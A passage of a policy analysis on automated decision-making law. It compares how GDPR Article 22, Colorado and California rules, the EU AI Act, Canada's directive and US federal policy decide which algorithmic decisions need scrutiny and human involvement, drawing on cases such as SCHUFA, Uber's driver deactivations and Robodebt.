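Green warns that having a person review decisions also makes it easier for vendors and agencies to shift the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers for relying on the match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had said it was wrong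 96% of the time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer who takes the blame for an automated system's errors a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits best when the reviewer is responsible on paper but has no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched videos of a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to choose an action in each emergency. An AI system left them with six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. Those with only one made better decisions than the others, but felt less responsible if the drone crashed. Accuracy and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six options.

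The system in this experiment always left a correct action available until the last round, so the study doesn't test whether people catch its errors. It does show why it's difficult for human review to provide both safety and accountability. Performance improved only when people had no meaningful choice left, and it's hard to see why they should then be accountable for the result.

Fear of blame can also change decisions in unintended ways. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright compared bail cases where judges received a recommendation with similar cases where they didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40% in borderline cases. She argues that the recommendation protects judges, who can point to it if the defendant later commits a crime.

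A Swiss field experiment found that a prediction can have the opposite of its intended effect. Arni and Körtner's *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026) used data from 2013 and 2014 on 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their cases. The employment service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people likely to be unemployed for a long time. Instead, caseworkers gave more attention to people predicted to be unemployed for a short time. These people were more likely to get a second meeting within a month and then left unemployment faster.

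Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves. If the algorithm predicts that someone will find a job quickly and they don't, a supervisor may blame the caseworker, whereas a prediction of a long wait gives the caseworker an excuse. This is an interpretation, since the experiment measured meetings and unemployment rather than motives, but it fits the finding that the effect was largest where the caseworker had also expected a short wait. The caseworkers understood the predictions and had full authority over how to use them, but the better information still led them to shift effort away from the people the programme was meant to help.

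The reviewer does not always take the blame. The Dutch affair, for example, brought down a government. Some operators also have control that they fail to use. Green accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they couldn't have made the facial-recognition system more accurate or decided whether the city should have it. He concludes that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show evidence that its planned human review works.

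## Which decisions should trigger scrutiny?

A person at the end of the process often misses a system's errors, so some systems need checks outside that process, such as an impact assessment before use or a right of appeal afterwards. Not every system can be checked this way, since an office that had to assess its spellchecker as thoroughly as its fraud model would probably do both badly. Lawmakers therefore have to say which decisions require these checks. They mostly agree on what makes a decision serious, but differ on who should judge whether a decision qualifies. The EU's data protection law largely leaves this to courts and regulators, case by case. Colorado and California have listed the serious decisions in advance, and Canada's federal government has its departments use a questionnaire.

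### What makes a decision serious

Six criteria come up repeatedly. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider some version of each before adding to the Act's list of high-risk uses.

- Severity is how badly a wrong decision harms the person it concerns.
- Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm, and how soon.
- Scale is the number of people the system makes decisions about.
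- Dependence is how much a person needs what the decider controls.
- Alternatives are other places where the person could get the same thing.
- Contestability is the person's ability to find out about the decision and get it changed.

The right level of scrutiny is obvious for some decisions. When a streaming service recommends a film that a viewer dislikes, the viewer loses an evening at most and can choose another film. The only reason for concern is the number of viewers affected. Suppose instead that Dana's benefits office stops her benefit because a model predicts that she is no longer eligible. She loses her income, and no other office pays the benefit, though she does get a letter and a right of appeal.

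Shift assignment is harder to judge because the severity of a cut in hours depends on the worker's circumstances, which the employer may not know. Sam, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns $20 an hour. Software that predicts which workers will turn up on time cuts his week from 32 hours to 20, which costs him $240. He could look for another job, but he wouldn't find one in time to make up that week's pay. A student who lives with her parents might hardly mind losing the same 12 hours.

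### Where the criteria conflict

Scale and severity can conflict, so it makes sense to use severity to decide whether a decision needs scrutiny at all, and scale to decide how much scrutiny is worth paying for. Suppose a bad film recommendation does one unit of harm and a wrongly stopped benefit does 10,000. A service that makes 50 million bad recommendations then does as much total harm as an office that wrongly stops 5,000 benefits. Few people would accept that the two deserve equal scrutiny, because no viewer has suffered more than trivial harm. Scale matters for spending because it spreads the cost of scrutiny. An assessment that costs £50,000 adds 50p to each of 100,000 decisions, but £500 to each of 100.

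Reversibility can mean that a decision can be changed or that its effects can be undone, and people easily confuse the two. An office that stops a tenant's benefit can restore it and pay the arrears in an afternoon, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. The Australian government refunded debts collected under its automated Robodebt scheme years after people had struggled to pay them. If deployers consider only whether they can change a decision, almost every decision will look reversible.

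The number of alternatives a person has can also be misleading. A rejected job applicant can apply to other employers, but if they all use the same screening model, each may reject the applicant too. An employer usually doesn't know what software its competitors use, so it can't reliably apply this criterion by itself.

Contestability is unusual because the deployer controls it. If a good appeal process reduces the scrutiny a system gets, deployers have a reason to set one up. That helps people if the process works, but a deployer could also reduce scrutiny with an appeal form that hardly anyone finds.

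The most harmful decisions are not always the hardest to contest. Losing a benefit is usually worse than missing an interview, but the person who loses a benefit knows it and can appeal, while an applicant rejected by software may never find out. Advance scrutiny may therefore be more valuable for hiring software, since nobody else will report its errors. But an appeal process is a weak reason to exempt a system that makes the same mistake about thousands of people. Under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, each successful appeal corrected only one debt.

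### An open standard

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It doesn't list specific domains. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. If a statute entitles Dana to a benefit, stopping the benefit changes her legal position. The second half of the test is much less clear. In 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities said that a decision could qualify if it significantly affected someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, had a lasting effect, or led to exclusion or discrimination. They also gave examples, but a deployer whose case isn't among them has to guess whether it qualifies.

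Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Article 22 applies to Uber's software, which automatically matches drivers with passengers. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam found that the matching did not affect drivers significantly enough for the article to apply, but in 2023 the appeal court found that it did. In the two years between the rulings, Uber and its drivers did not know whether a system in daily use met the standard.

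The test in Article 22 concerns a decision's effect on one person, so the number of people affected makes no difference. A system that slightly underpays a million people may therefore never meet the test.

### Lists of domains

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by naming seven covered domains. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's page on the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces an AI law the state enacted in 2024.

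Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists eight areas and names particular uses within each. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) have a shorter list, defining a "significant decision" as one that results in the provision or denial of services or opportunities in five domains.

The table also includes two government schemes for comparison. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which binds US federal agencies, defines the "high-impact" category in the American inventory.

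| Law or policy | Domains covered | Notable omissions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any, if the effect on the person is legal or similarly significant | None by subject | 25 May 2018 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Education, employment, home rental and purchase, lending and finance, insurance, health care, essential government services and benefits | Policing, contract work, advertising, content moderation, most fraud prevention | 1 January 2027 |
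| California, "significant decisions" | Lending and basic banking, housing, education, employment and contract work, health care | Insurance, public benefits, policing, advertising | 1 January 2027 (1 January 2026 for impact assessments of new uses) |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, courts and elections | Private renting, car and home insurance, most pricing and advertising | 2 December 2027 |
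| Canada, directive on automated decisions | Any administrative decision by a federal department within its scope | Private companies, provinces | 1 April 2020 |
| US, memorandum M-25-21 | Civil rights, education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, government services, health, safety, infrastructure | Private companies, state governments, national security systems | April 2026 |

In December 2026, California's list already determines which new uses need an impact assessment, but the state's other duties for automated decisions don't start until January. Colorado's list and the EU's don't bind deployers yet. The EU's was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it. A separate group of high-risk systems built into regulated products,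 or used as their safety components, now has until 2 August 2028. Existing systems come under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### California's dates and drafts

Section 7200(b) of California's regulations gives businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply, and the agency's announcement, CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), has the same date. At least one law firm note, Skadden's *California Finalizes CCPA Regulations for Automated Decision-Making Technology* by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, wrongly says the duties for automated decisions begin on 1 April 2027. The firm may have taken that date from other parts of the rules, where it is the deadline for sending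 documents to the agency.

Impact assessments, which California calls risk assessments, have a separate timetable. Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to complete one before it starts a new use of the technology for significant decisions. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that were already under way.

Descriptions of California's list can also be out of date. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, another law firm's guide, includes insurance and "essential goods or services", which were in an earlier draft but not in the final definition. That draft would also have required assessments for "extensive profiling". CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency removed this category after public comments, including its thresholds for profiling people in public places and for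 behavioural advertising. A business that relied on the earlier version could spend money on compliance it doesn't need, and an insurance customer could expect protection that the final definition doesn't provide.

### Who is outside the lists

A law's list of covered domains can mislead people about their protection, because not everyone working in a listed domain has to comply. Colorado's act lists insurance, but it treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they come under a separate state law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. It also lists health care, but exempts most hospitals, clinics and health insurers that come under the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers or assess patients for financial help.

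California's rules apply only to businesses, so they exclude government agencies and many non-profits, as well as most small firms. According to the employment law firm Littler, a business is generally covered only if it has annual revenue above $26.6 million or processes large volumes of personal data. These thresholds are a crude way to account for scale. They spare a landlord with six flats the paperwork, but an applicant refused one of those flats because of a bad score is harmed as much as if the landlord were large. The Colorado General Assembly set no revenue threshold.

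The two states also define work differently. Colorado's employment domain covers work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out independent contractors. California covers some contract work. Its list includes the allocation of work "for employees", while its provision on pay extends to "per-assignment compensation". California's rules could therefore cover a contract delivery driver when software sets the fee for a job, but not when it assigns the job.

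### Canada's four levels

Canada's directive places each system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The level depends on the system's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that the department completes.

| Level | Likely impact | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term |
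| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

A decision may affect people's rights, health, economic interests, dignity or privacy, or an ecosystem. Rating that impact on four levels allows moderate scrutiny of moderately serious decisions, whereas a list of decisions that need scrutiny has to include each one or leave it out.

But in the descriptions, severity and permanence increase together, so some harms don't fit a single row. A night in a detention cell is severe but brief, and a wrong note on a file that adds ten minutes to every border crossing is mild but may last for life.

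A department scores a system by adding up points from questions about the project, the data, the algorithm and the decision, then dividing by the maximum possible. A score of up to 25% is level I, up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV. The department also gets points for precautions such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it can reduce its impact score by 15%. For example, a score of 55% is level III, but the reduction lowers it to 55 × 0.85, or about 47%, which is level II.

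Adding points lets low scores on some questions offset a high score on another. A simple model with well-documented data could make a devastating decision and still end up in the middle of the scale. The reduction for precautions also combines how much harm a wrong decision would do with how hard the department has tried to avoid one, and a regulator may want to keep these separate. Dana needs her benefit just as much when the department has consulted experts. But the questionnaire does make officials consider each criterion before they launch a system. A court can't consider the criteria that early, and a deployer reading a list doesn't have to.

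### How laws leave out trivial uses

To exclude trivial uses, Colorado's act exempts a list of technologies, including calculators, spellcheckers, spam filters, firewalls and databases. It also exempts low-stakes or routine decisions, such as ordinary scheduling, customer service triage and personalised classroom exercises.

Exempting technologies lets deployers tell quickly whether a rule covers them, but a tool that is harmless in most uses can have serious effects in others. Suppose an employer accepts job applications by email and its spam filter deletes one in fifty. Those applicants lose their chance at the job because of an automated classification. The CPPA also exempts spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets, but only if "they do not replace human decisionmaking". The Colorado General Assembly attached a similar condition only to spreadsheets, which must require human analysis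 and not use machine learning. It attached no such condition to calculators or spam filters.

This matters because some very harmful software has been simple. Robodebt, for example, consisted mostly of division. A court would probably reject the argument that a system that sends debt notices is just a calculator, but California's wording would rule it out from the start.

Colorado's exemption for routine decisions is safer because it depends on the decision's effect. It applies only if the decision does not materially influence someone's eligibility, selection, pay, price or access in a covered domain. The British model ranks benefit claimants' messages by risk of harm. In most offices, ranking messages is ordinary customer service triage, but a wrong ranking by this model could delay help to someone in danger. An American agency with a similar tool would have to ask whether the ranking affects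 access to a government service, whatever the agency calls the process.

California doesn't count a housing decision as significant if it depends solely on whether the home is vacant or whether the payment went through. Software that rejects a booking because someone else has the room therefore needs no impact assessment, but it may need one if it rejects a tenant because of a predicted risk of arrears.

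### A film, a shift and a benefit

The film recommendation falls outside all of these rules. Entertainment is not on any of the lists, Colorado expressly exempts product recommendations, and watching a disappointing film is not a significant effect under the GDPR.

Sam's lost hours are harder to classify. Colorado exempts "routine scheduling", which easily covers a rota that gives everyone alternate Saturdays. But Sam has lost more than a third of his pay, so his employer would struggle to show that the software had no material influence on compensation. California's rules explicitly list the assignment of work to employees. In Europe, the Amsterdam appeal court's ruling on Uber suggests that Article 22 could apply.

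Annex III covers the allocation of tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, so it would include software that predicts Sam's reliability. It probably wouldn't include software that predicts a quiet week and cuts everybody's hours, even if Sam lost the same $240. That distinction makes sense if the purpose is to stop employers from judging people unfairly by their data, but less sense if the purpose is to protect people from sudden losses of income.

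Terminating a benefit is the most serious of the three. It clearly has legal effects under the GDPR, and Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. In Canada, ending a federal benefit would fit the level III description if the harm were high and hard to reverse, but the final level would depend on the rest of the questionnaire.

In the United States, whether a decision is covered depends on who runs the programme. M-25-21 applies to federal agencies but not state ones, and California's rules apply to neither because they cover only businesses. Colorado's list includes public benefits, but the act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". That definition clearly covers a contractor that runs a benefits system for the state, but a state agency could argue that it doesn't do business. Colorado's attorney general must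 adopt rules on parts of the act by 1 January 2027 and may use those rules to clarify other parts. For now, the worker whose shift was cut has more certain coverage in California than the claimant with no income has in either state.

### Fraud prevention

If Dana's office were in Colorado and had stopped her benefit because of suspected fraud, it could also argue that the decision was exempt. The Colorado General Assembly excluded from consequential decisions any "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity checks, monitoring and reporting controls "required under state or federal law". A deployer could read those last words as applying only to the reporting controls, which would exempt almost any anti-fraud system. A claimant would say they apply to the whole list, so only legally required checks are exempt.

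If the exemption is read broadly, it covers much of what has gone wrong in public benefits. The Dutch government could have described its childcare benefits model as protection against fraud or error, and the Australian government could have described Robodebt the same way. Dana's original flag also came from a fraud model. The delay the flag caused arguably isn't serious enough to need much scrutiny, but a refusal based on it would be.

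There are good reasons to treat fraud differently: criminals will avoid the signs a bank looks for if it publishes them, and a bank may need to stop a suspicious transfer within seconds, before anyone can send a notice. But keeping detection methods secret doesn't require exempting the whole decision. Colorado's act already has a separate clause that lets deployers withhold information if disclosure would compromise legally required anti-fraud programmes. California's rules have no general exemption for fraud prevention, but they let a business leave out of its notices anything that would weaken its ability to resist fraud. The decision itself is still covered, so a customer refused a loan because a system wrongly suspected fraud could still have rights there.

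The EU takes a position between the two. Annex III of its AI Act covers credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. This exemption is part of the item on credit, so it doesn't automatically apply to a system that a public authority uses to revoke benefits.

### Individual prices

Companies can use personal data to charge one customer more than another. Whether this is a consequential decision depends mostly on the size of the difference. Colorado's act covers a differentiated price in one of its domains only if the price is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access, or otherwise fundamentally alter access. Suppose similar tenants pay $1,500 a month for similar flats, and software quotes one applicant $1,560. The extra 4% probably wouldn't count, since most people who could pay the lower rent could pay the higher one. If the quote were $2,100, the applicant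 very likely couldn't afford the flat.

If a company overcharged 50,000 tenants by $60 a month, it would collect an extra $36 million a year without coming near the threshold for any of them. Colorado's test applies to each tenant separately, so it puts severity ahead of scale, as in the film example. But losing $720 a year matters much more to a tenant on a low income than a disappointing film does. A test based on both the individual loss and the total would handle such cases better.

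In California, a decision is significant if it results in the provision or denial of a service, and the definition mentions pay but not prices. A lender that approves a loan at a high rate has still provided the loan. The California Privacy Protection Agency lists "charging consumers higher prices" among the harms a business may consider in a risk assessment, but a business has to write one only if something else requires it. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers pricing in life and health insurance but leaves out most other prices set for individuals. The European data protection authorities advise that a price can have a significant effect if it is high enough to keep someone from buying the good or service, which is close to Colorado's view.

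### Advertising and content moderation

Colorado and California both exclude advertising. This is understandable for products such as shoes, but adverts can also determine who finds out that a job or flat is available. Suppose an employer's software shows a vacancy mainly to men because men have clicked on similar adverts. The women who never see it don't apply, so there is no later decision about them to examine. The criteria conflict here as well. The harm to any one woman is small and uncertain, since she might not have wanted the job, but she has no chance of contesting it. Annex III includes AI that places targeted job adverts but leaves out adverts for products such as shoes, which seems a better boundary than a blanket exemption.

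Content moderation, the removal or restriction of what people post online, also usually matters little to the individual. Someone whose joke is removed can post another. But for a person who earns a living from videos, losing an account can be much like losing a job. The Colorado General Assembly exempted content moderation without distinguishing between these cases. The EU regulates it mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and requires most of them to handle complaints. A state might reasonably exclude moderation from a law designed for loans and benefits, since a platform makes millions of moderation decisions a day, but the exemption is easier to defend where another law covers moderation, as in Europe.

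### Lists and standards

If the rules list the decisions that trigger scrutiny, a deployer can usually find out in an afternoon whether its system is covered, and so can the person affected. But harms outside the list, however serious, go unexamined until someone changes it. An open standard like Article 22 of the GDPR can cover a harm that nobody had thought of when the EU adopted it in 2016, but it leaves deployers unsure whether it applies to them. Somebody usually has to complain or sue to settle the question, and a company can afford a two-year case more easily than a driver can.

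The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in a 1992 article on rules and standards that a precise rule costs more to write, while a vague standard costs more each time somebody applies it. Suppose that adding one kind of system to a list costs €1 million in research and drafting but saves each deployer €5,000 in legal advice. The addition saves money overall once more than 200 deployers use that kind of system. By this reasoning, lists suit common uses such as credit scoring and CV screening, and standards suit rare or new ones.

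Lists are less precise in practice than they look. The European Commission's draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk have 451 numbered paragraphs, and they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Much of the difficulty comes from general-purpose products, because whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, which its supplier describes. Under the draft, a supplier can't avoid the rules by banning hiring uses in its terms of service if its sales material shows the product ranking job applicants.

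A law that lists covered uses can also provide for updating the list. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add or remove uses without a new law, but it can add them only within the eight existing areas. Car insurance or tenant screening might fit under essential services, while content moderation would be hard to fit anywhere. Colorado's attorney general can write rules to clarify the act, but adding an eighth domain would presumably require new legislation.

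The American federal memorandum combines the two methods. It defines high-impact uses by the significance of their effect, and it also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system. The 2025 inventory contains about one rebuttal for every four high-impact labels. Some of those rebuttals may be sound, but the agencies were judging their own systems, and a successful rebuttal saved them work.

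Combining a list with a general clause still seems better than using either alone, provided that someone other than the deployer checks the rebuttals. Deployers of common systems could see from the list whether their decisions need scrutiny, and the general clause would cover decisions of similar severity, such as those that cost a video creator an account or price a tenant out of a flat. Companies near the boundary would face some of the uncertainty that Uber did. A regulator could reduce it by publishing its rulings and adding recurring uses to the list.

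## How much influence must the system have before rules apply?

Most laws on automated decisions apply only when the system has had enough influence on the result, and they differ widely on how much is enough. A dismissal or a refused loan can therefore fall outside the rules because a person made the final choice, even if every list of serious decisions includes it. The narrowest laws exclude a decision if an employee really could have changed it, while the widest apply whenever the system's output helped shape the decision, whatever the employee's role.

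### "Solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". In their 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities advised that a company can't avoid the article by having someone simply approve the system's output. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The question is harder when one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. A lender's employee may have real authority and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this situation in case C-634/21, on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

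SCHUFA sells lenders estimates of how likely a person is to repay, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

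OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that it could. The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

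Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court applied these conditions to SCHUFA's calculation rather than to the lender's refusal, where an employee's involvement might have meant the second was not met. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court considered the word broad enough to include the result of calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

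The lender's employee can therefore affect only how much influence the score has, not whether it was solely automated. If the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing it is a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU also had a practical reason for this reading. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scoring, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't have that information, so OQ would have had no way to get the explanation she was entitled to.

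The court set no percentage at which a score stops having a "determining role". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants is close to the facts of the case. If it refused 60 and approved the other 40 after checking their income, its staff would clearly be contributing something, but it is unclear whether the score would still have a determining role. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions also doesn't prove that a bank relies on the scores, because a bank that checked everybody's payslips first might refuse the same 98 people without them.

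It's also unclear how far the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores. The court's broad definition of a decision would apply, but the argument about missing explanations wouldn't, since the bank would know how its own model worked.

SCHUFA did not have to stop scoring immediately. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Germany's law on credit scores regulates their use but not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that the law was compatible with Article 22. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* notes that the question of compatibility went back to that court.

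### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The decision covers 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL worked with the Dutch authority, which handled the case because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU.

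Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The regulator found no human intervention in any of these decisions, and considered them significant because a driver with a blocked account couldn't earn anything through Uber. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* reports that the regulator also found Uber had not properly told drivers about the automated decisions.

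Uber denies much of this and said it would appeal. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

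The dispute over permanent deactivations is mostly about facts, and Uber's records should show whether a person reviewed each case before the driver lost the account. Temporary deactivations also raise a legal question. Suppose the software blocks a driver on Friday evening and an employee restores the account on Monday. The employee has made a real decision, but only after the driver lost a weekend's income. Uber's appeal process lets drivers get mistakes corrected, but it doesn't involve a person when the software blocks the account. Uber's better argument may be that a short suspension isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though that is hard to argue for someone who drives full time.

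The count of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126 gives a misleadingly high figure of about €6.5 million per driver. The regulator also based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover. Uber may still get the fine reduced. Sterling notes that large fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals.

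### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would keep the word "solely" and mainly change the exception for contracts, which a company could use even if a person could have made the decision instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. For example, a lender that designed its service around instant online approval could argue that automated refusals were necessary too.

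An early compromise draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. That draft is now a poor guide to the Council's position, because it also dropped a narrower definition of personal data, and the text the Council approved on 21 October 2026 included a narrower definition again, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The European Parliament had not adopted a position at that point, and the two still have to negotiate the final wording. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

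### Red, amber and green candidates

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a decision with only a token reviewer still counts. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision came from profiling.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, compared this test with how employers recruit. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The evidence suggested that many were making solely automated decisions, because managers with large numbers of applications concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to read the answers of low-scoring applicants.

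In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can open every candidate's answers, but spends their time on the green candidates, looks at some amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. If the manager instead weighs every score against the candidate's answers and other evidence, such as a CV, the manager's involvement is meaningful.

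The same tool can support a decision about one applicant and make the decision about another. An employer therefore can't decide once, for the whole system, whether it supports decisions or makes them, and it can't rely on its written procedure if managers don't follow it. It also can't count the design of the scoring as human involvement in a decision, because people did that work long before anyone applied.

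The regulator allows employers either to make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate, or to let the system decide and provide the safeguards that the law requires. These include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

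When the ICO published these findings, its guidance on the new test was still a draft open for consultation. Employers who use that draft should check whether a final version has replaced it.

### Replacing the manager, or relying on the score

California's privacy regulations apply to technology used to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They define the second phrase more narrowly than it sounds, as using the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The threshold is therefore close to the British one. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision.

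California's SB 947 covers more of the decisions that people make with a system's help. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it will apply to discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on the output must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

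The reviewer can corroborate a score with personnel files, witness interviews or examples of the employee's work. But the law also lets the reviewer use the data that produced the score. Suppose a warehouse system gives a worker a low productivity score because her scanner was faulty for a week. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner log will find that the two match. Experiments on risk scores suggest that people who see only the model's inputs seldom improve on its predictions.

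When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also give her a separate plain-language notice explaining that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used, and the employer may not retaliate if she does. No matter how little it relies on the system, an employer may not use it to infer protected characteristics, such as race or disability, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

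The statute doesn't define "primarily". In *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* (2026), the law firm Fisher Phillips pointed out the same gap in an earlier California bill, with no clear guidance on the "tipping point" between sole and primary reliance. The line between primary and lesser reliance is just as unclear. A manager might consider a score, an attendance record and a supervisor's complaint, and not know which of them mattered most.

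SB 947 partly addresses this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible, because the employer has the records. However, the clause that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. An employer that dismissed somebody could therefore argue that the burden never shifted. A court would probably reject this argument, since the same sentence also mentions termination, but the employee might have to litigate the point.

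The wording seems to be left over from a broader bill. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee", removed deactivation from the main duties, and took out a worker's right to sue for damages. Earlier versions would also have stopped employers from relying only or mainly on customer ratings for employment decisions, according to analyses published by the California Legislature. The final law omits this rule, although automated deactivation over low ratings was a large part of the Dutch case against Uber.

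California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. According to the National Law Review article, employees can sue on the state's behalf to recover penalties but can't use this law to claim lost wages or compensation for distress. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, so a serious case could cost an employer much more than the $500 penalty. The law doesn't cover employees whose union contract expressly waives it and protects them from algorithmic management in other ways.

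### "Materially influence"

Colorado's act applies to technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Under the act's definition, the system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, such as by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

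The list of examples treats ranking and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome, even if nobody can prove that the result would have been different without them. This counts against the argument a deployer could make that an output had no effect because the manager would have reached the same decision anyway. If the act required proof of a different result, it would rarely apply, since few organisations record what their staff would have decided alone. The state's attorney general may issue rules with presumptions and examples to settle this.

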